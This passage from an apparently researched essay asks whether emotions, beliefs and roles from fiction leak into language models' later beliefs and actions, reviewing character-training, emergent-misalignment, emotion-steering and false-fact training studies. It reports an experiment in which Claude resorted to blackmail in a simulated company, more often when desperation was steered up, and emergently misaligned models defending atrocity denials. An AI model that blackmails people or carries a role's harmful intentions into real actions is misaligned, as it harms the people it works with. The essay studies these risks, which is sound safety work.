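| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged. It defended 65% of the true statements the character would have accepted, 14% of the character's false beliefs, and 0.5% of the false statements the character would have rejected. It often stayed in character while withdrawing a claim. Models given their role only in the context defended the character's false beliefs even less often.

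Roles had a small effect on the probes. With every method, the character's false beliefs scored as more true, relative to the control falsehoods, than they had before, though still closer to false than to true. Part of this effect depended little on the particular role. In Llama, 32 facts from other characters' lives had about three quarters of the effect that facts from the right character's life had.

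Open Character Training went further than this, raising the probe scores for the character's false beliefs, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The misaligned models were tested on different false claims, and their probe scores shifted most on denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. The 0.12 for Open Character Training is also a shift relative to the control falsehoods. The two character methods still differed when the researchers compared them in the same way later in Llama's processing, with a shift of 0.20 for Open Character Training and −0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning.

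Both instruments have weaknesses. A truth probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is. The challenge may partly measure stubbornness, since the misaligned models also defended harmless errors at high rates. But the two agree to some extent. The fine-tuned models defended a statement about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

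A bigger problem for the study of leakage is that the models with trained characters still had the written instruction in their context during the tests, so testing them was like questioning an actor during a performance. If the Darwin character in Open Character Training defends the aether, the model may just be playing Darwin more convincingly. The probe scores make that explanation less likely, but a test with the instruction removed would show more directly how the role still affects the model.

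### Emotional stories and later answers

Researchers have tested whether upsetting text changes what a model does next. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave language models a questionnaire designed to measure human anxiety. Six models answered it consistently, with scores comparable to people's. Anxiety-inducing prompts changed the scores and increased bias on a test covering racism and ageism. The more anxiety a prompt conveyed, the more bias increased.

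Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tried to reverse the effect with relaxation exercises. They gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire, with items such as "I am tense" and total scores from 20 to 80. With no story, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After stories of traumatic experiences, it averaged 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. Neutral texts raised the score less than the traumatic stories did and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did.

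These differences are large, but they may not be leakage. Each item came straight after about 300 words of somebody's first-person account, so a model that continues the text in the narrator's voice should answer that it is tense, and that answer would describe the narrator. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the anxiety a metaphor, and they didn't test whether the scores affected anything else GPT-4 did. They also didn't compare a story labeled as fiction with the same story labeled as real, so a leakage ratio can't be calculated from their figures.

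Later experiments measured performance, and the effects were mostly small. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. Accuracy usually changed very little in the three models they tested, and stronger wording made little further difference. The effects varied more on questions about social situations.

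In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to the experiments on human imagination. They had small models write a scene that would arouse a given emotion, left it in the context, and then had them play 100 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task. Mood affects how quickly people learn to avoid the losing decks in this game, but emotion had no significant effect on the models on average. Anger made one simple agent settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made the same kind of agent settle later when it ran on a different model. With so many combinations of model, agent and measure, some of these differences may be due to chance.

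An influence can also change a model's choices without much changing its beliefs. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Pleasant images raised risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky investment was good. This resembles Gendler's cases of alief, in which people know that the fudge is only fudge and still don't want it. The result shows that researchers can miss an influence on a model's choices if they ask only about its beliefs. The images were not fiction, so it doesn't show that stories have the same effect.

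### Emotion concepts inside the model

Researchers can study emotion in a model by adding emotional words to its prompt. They can also use steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly, as *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) explains. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used steering on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goldenberg and Gross summarize and criticize the results in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026).

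The Anthropic researchers found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, which followed the emotional content of a conversation and influenced the model's output. In a simulated company, Claude used blackmail in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened the representation of desperation and weakened that of calm, the rate rose to 72%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", without saying whether it feels anything. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering emotion also changed the behavior of much smaller models, with 124 million to 3 billion weights.

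Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion must both interpret a situation flexibly and reorganize how the whole system deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to flee. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence of flexible interpretation in Claude but think the reorganization is missing, because each step of the model's computation has the same fixed structure whatever emotion it represents. They suspect that the researchers found the model's knowledge of emotional concepts, which influences its output as any other part of the context does. Their objection is not that Claude lacks a body or conscious feelings.

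This is close to the dispute between Sacco and Scarantino over emotions at fiction, which also depends on whether a state has to prepare someone for action. The blackmail result counts somewhat against Goldenberg and Gross, since a large change in how often a system takes a particular action looks like part of an action tendency. But the result doesn't show the lasting change in attention and priorities that they also require.

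The steering experiment shows that a representation of desperation can affect an action when researchers strengthen it from outside, but it doesn't show that a story can have a lasting effect on the model's actions. A sad story might activate the same representation much more weakly, or only while the model is writing about the sad character. To test for leakage, researchers would have to measure the representation during a story, end the story, and see whether both the representation and the model's actions in an unrelated task still differ from what they would have been without the story.

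### Training on text marked false

Models follow a "fiction" label well when they read it in context, but poorly when it is part of their training data. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes an experiment by Mayne and colleagues with 10,000 invented documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notes before and after each document said that none of it had happened. Models easily follow the notes when they read such a document in context, but models fine-tuned on the documents came to assert that Sheeran had won, which Mayne and colleagues call "negation neglect". They found a similar effect on behavior, as models trained on examples of misbehavior labeled as forbidden adopted it nearly as often as models trained on the same examples without the label.

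Penman repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with four sets of false claims. After training on documents with the notes, the model identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time, compared with an average of 15% without any notes. Penman then taught a module what weight changes should look like when a model treats a text as fiction, and used it to edit the changes that training makes. Models trained through this module called the claims fictional about 91% of the time. The model could therefore store a claim as fictional, but ordinary training did not lead it to do so.

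The difference between context and weights also appears when researchers want a model to accept a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. When the claim was in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned it in a debate. After training on documents that assumed the claim, the model usually defended it. It held less firmly to claims that contradicted basic science. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat tagged facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the model still abandoned the facts when users disputed them over several turns.

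A claim that a model repeats reliably may have little influence on what it does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content, including wrong capital cities. In direct tests, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true content.

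Warnings about a particular error help people who read false facts in stories, but labeling the whole story false in notes around the Sheeran documents did not help the models. The closest human case is the bottle labeled "not poison", though people still had the correct belief about what was in the bottle. By this comparison, the models' quarantine during training is much worse than people's. However, the amounts of exposure differ enormously, and no study has had people read 10,000 articles about an imaginary Olympic victory.

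### How far the comparison holds

When a story in a language model's context affects its later output, the effect only partly resembles Fisher's immediate contagion, because the story usually stays in the context word for word, as if a filmgoer walking home were still watching part of the film. The effect need not fade with time, but deleting the text removes it completely, whereas no actor can completely remove the effects of a role.

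A change to a model's weights resembles delayed contagion, which Fisher attributes to habit. Both come from repetition and can show up when nobody has mentioned the role. However, habits fade without practice, while weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. Developers also train a model on a role, often because they want to change it, whereas an actor rehearsing the part of a murderer hopes to remain the same person.

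According to Sturgeon and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and colleagues have argued that role-play is the best way to understand everything a chatbot says. Samuel Marks and colleagues hold that models constantly select whichever character best fits the context. If they are right, the helpful assistant is a character too. Unlike a mother who stops playing cops and robbers, a model that stops playing a villain to return to being an assistant would still be playing a role. A villain's trait that turned up in the assistant would therefore have leaked from one role into another.

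Researchers can still measure leakage from a role into the model by taking the assistant's ordinary behavior as the reference point, since users rely on that behavior. Beliefs may have a firmer reference point. Llama's probe scores for true and false statements changed little while it spoke as Darwin, so something about its representation of facts is common to the assistant and Darwin roles. Nobody has found a similar reference point for feelings or preferences. Leakage also runs from the model into the role. Zhang (2026) found in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* that characters often use facts they could not have perceived.

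The human profile also includes bodily responses, such as changes in heart rate and sweating, which a model doesn't have. Researchers can read a model's activations instead, and these are hard to adjust to please an experimenter. But an activation that represents fear is different from a body preparing to run, and treating them as equivalent would assume an answer to Goldenberg and Gross.

The comparison between people and language models is weakest for action. An actor who says "delete the files" on stage has only spoken, but an agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a command line, may delete the files by writing a single line. People use the time between an impulse and a deliberate act to consult their beliefs about what is real. An agent may also reason before it acts, but nothing guarantees that it will. The difference between a flinch and a deliberate act, which matters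 so much in people, may not show in an agent's output.

### Is the human baseline too lax?

People's strong feelings about fiction are tolerable because something else keeps people from acting on the story. The blackmail experiment suggests that a model's representation of desperation can affect its actions quite directly. If models lack whatever holds people back, allowing them as much emotional leakage from fiction as people have would allow more harmful actions than people commit.

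Even a rare failure matters more in a language model than in a person, because a model can play far more roles. If a model carried a character's intention into a real task once in 100,000 role-plays and played ten million roles a day, it would do so 100 times a day. A person with the same rate would probably never do it in a lifetime. Copies of a model also share the same fault, so they can all go wrong in the same way at once, which is unlikely in a troupe of actors.

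Leakage in people may also be a side effect of the emotional responses that help them plan well, as Gendler and Kovakovich argued. No one has shown that a model needs the same responses to plan well, so this excuse may not extend to models.

This argument is convincing for actions with serious consequences, but much less so for a model's answers to a questionnaire, where a high score harms nobody unless it changes something else.

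### Is it too strict?

A person watching a play has a stage, a ticket and an audience to show that the murder isn't real. A model may have only a few words to show this, in the same text as the murder. It also has to respond to its context to be useful. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports models' replies to patients with an unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel of the brain. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of replies to those who feared the treatment. A test that counted every change of tone after emotional text as leakage would penalize a model for adjusting its tone to the patient.

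GPT-4's score of 67.8 would count as high anxiety in a person, and a clinician might worry about it. In a model, the high score could disappear once the story is removed. The gambling experiment suggests that imagined moods affect some models' decisions less than they affect people's. Human standards for roles can also mislead. It would be alarming if weeks of rehearsal gave an actor a new outlook, but developers give the assistant its outlook through training and may want it to shape everything the model does.

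A story is easy to delete, but deleting it helps only if someone notices the problem and removes the text before an agent acts, and it doesn't undo changes to the weights. But where a story affects only the wording of a conversation, meeting the human baseline probably requires more separation between pretense and behavior than anyone needs.

### Does it apply at all?

Models learn from text that people wrote, including many descriptions of people upset by stories. A model might therefore show human-like leakage because it is imitating a person who gets upset by fiction. Its scores could match the human baseline for a different reason, and then the baseline would not predict what the model does next. A reminder that calms a person, for example, might have no effect on the model, or might make it write like someone who has calmed down. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable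 whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in a brain, and the same doubt applies to learning about models from brains.

Comparing language models with people requires the same task and the same measure, but not the same mechanism. For example, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading models a decision task designed for people and used human behavior as the baseline. They tested how far defaults, suggestions and highlighted information affected the models' choices.

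The objection is a good reason not to infer from human-like scores that a model has feelings or is safe. Researchers can still use the baseline to ask whether an agent acts on fiction more often than people do. Belief is the easiest channel to compare, since researchers can later ask people and models the same factual questions and challenge their answers. Bodily response is the hardest, and may have to be left out.

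### An experiment with people and agents

Calculating the leakage ratio requires a neutral, a fiction and a real condition, but most experiments on models lack at least one. The following design would include all three.

An agent orders supplies for a simulated bakery. Before it starts, it reads a passage about one of its suppliers, an invented company called Harlow Mills. In the neutral condition, the passage is about Harlow's new office. In the fiction condition, the agent plays a detective who discovers that Harlow's flour is contaminated, and the user then says that the story is over. In the real condition, the agent reads the same details in a safety notice. The agent then must order flour from Harlow or from a more expensive competitor. Human participants would do the same task on a screen and learn afterwards that Harlow doesn't exist.

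Researchers would record what the agent orders and, in separate runs, whether it says that Harlow's flour is unsafe. The figures below are invented.

| Invented measure | Neutral | Fiction | Real | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the flour is unsafe | 2% | 4% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Orders from the competitor | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0.10 |

In this example the story barely affects what the agent says about the flour but noticeably affects what it buys, much as in Zheng's experiment with images. If people scored 0.10 on orders too, the story would be affecting the agent's orders about as much as theirs. If they scored 0.01, it would be affecting the agent's orders ten times as much, though buying a slightly expensive bag of flour would still be harmless.

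To test the weights, researchers would train one copy of the model on documents about the contamination marked as fiction, another on the same documents without the mark, and a third on documents about the new office. They would give each copy the bakery task in a fresh conversation. Penman's results suggest a ratio near 1 for the model's statements. The ratio for orders could also be near 1 if the marked and unmarked documents both changed few orders, so researchers would need to report the percentages as well as the ratio.

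The main difficulty is in the real condition, where a model may treat the safety notice as part of a test and ignore it. That would lower the figure for real content and make the ratio too large. People may also suspect a test, but with a model, researchers can ask one copy whether the notice seems genuine and give the task to an identical copy that has not been asked.
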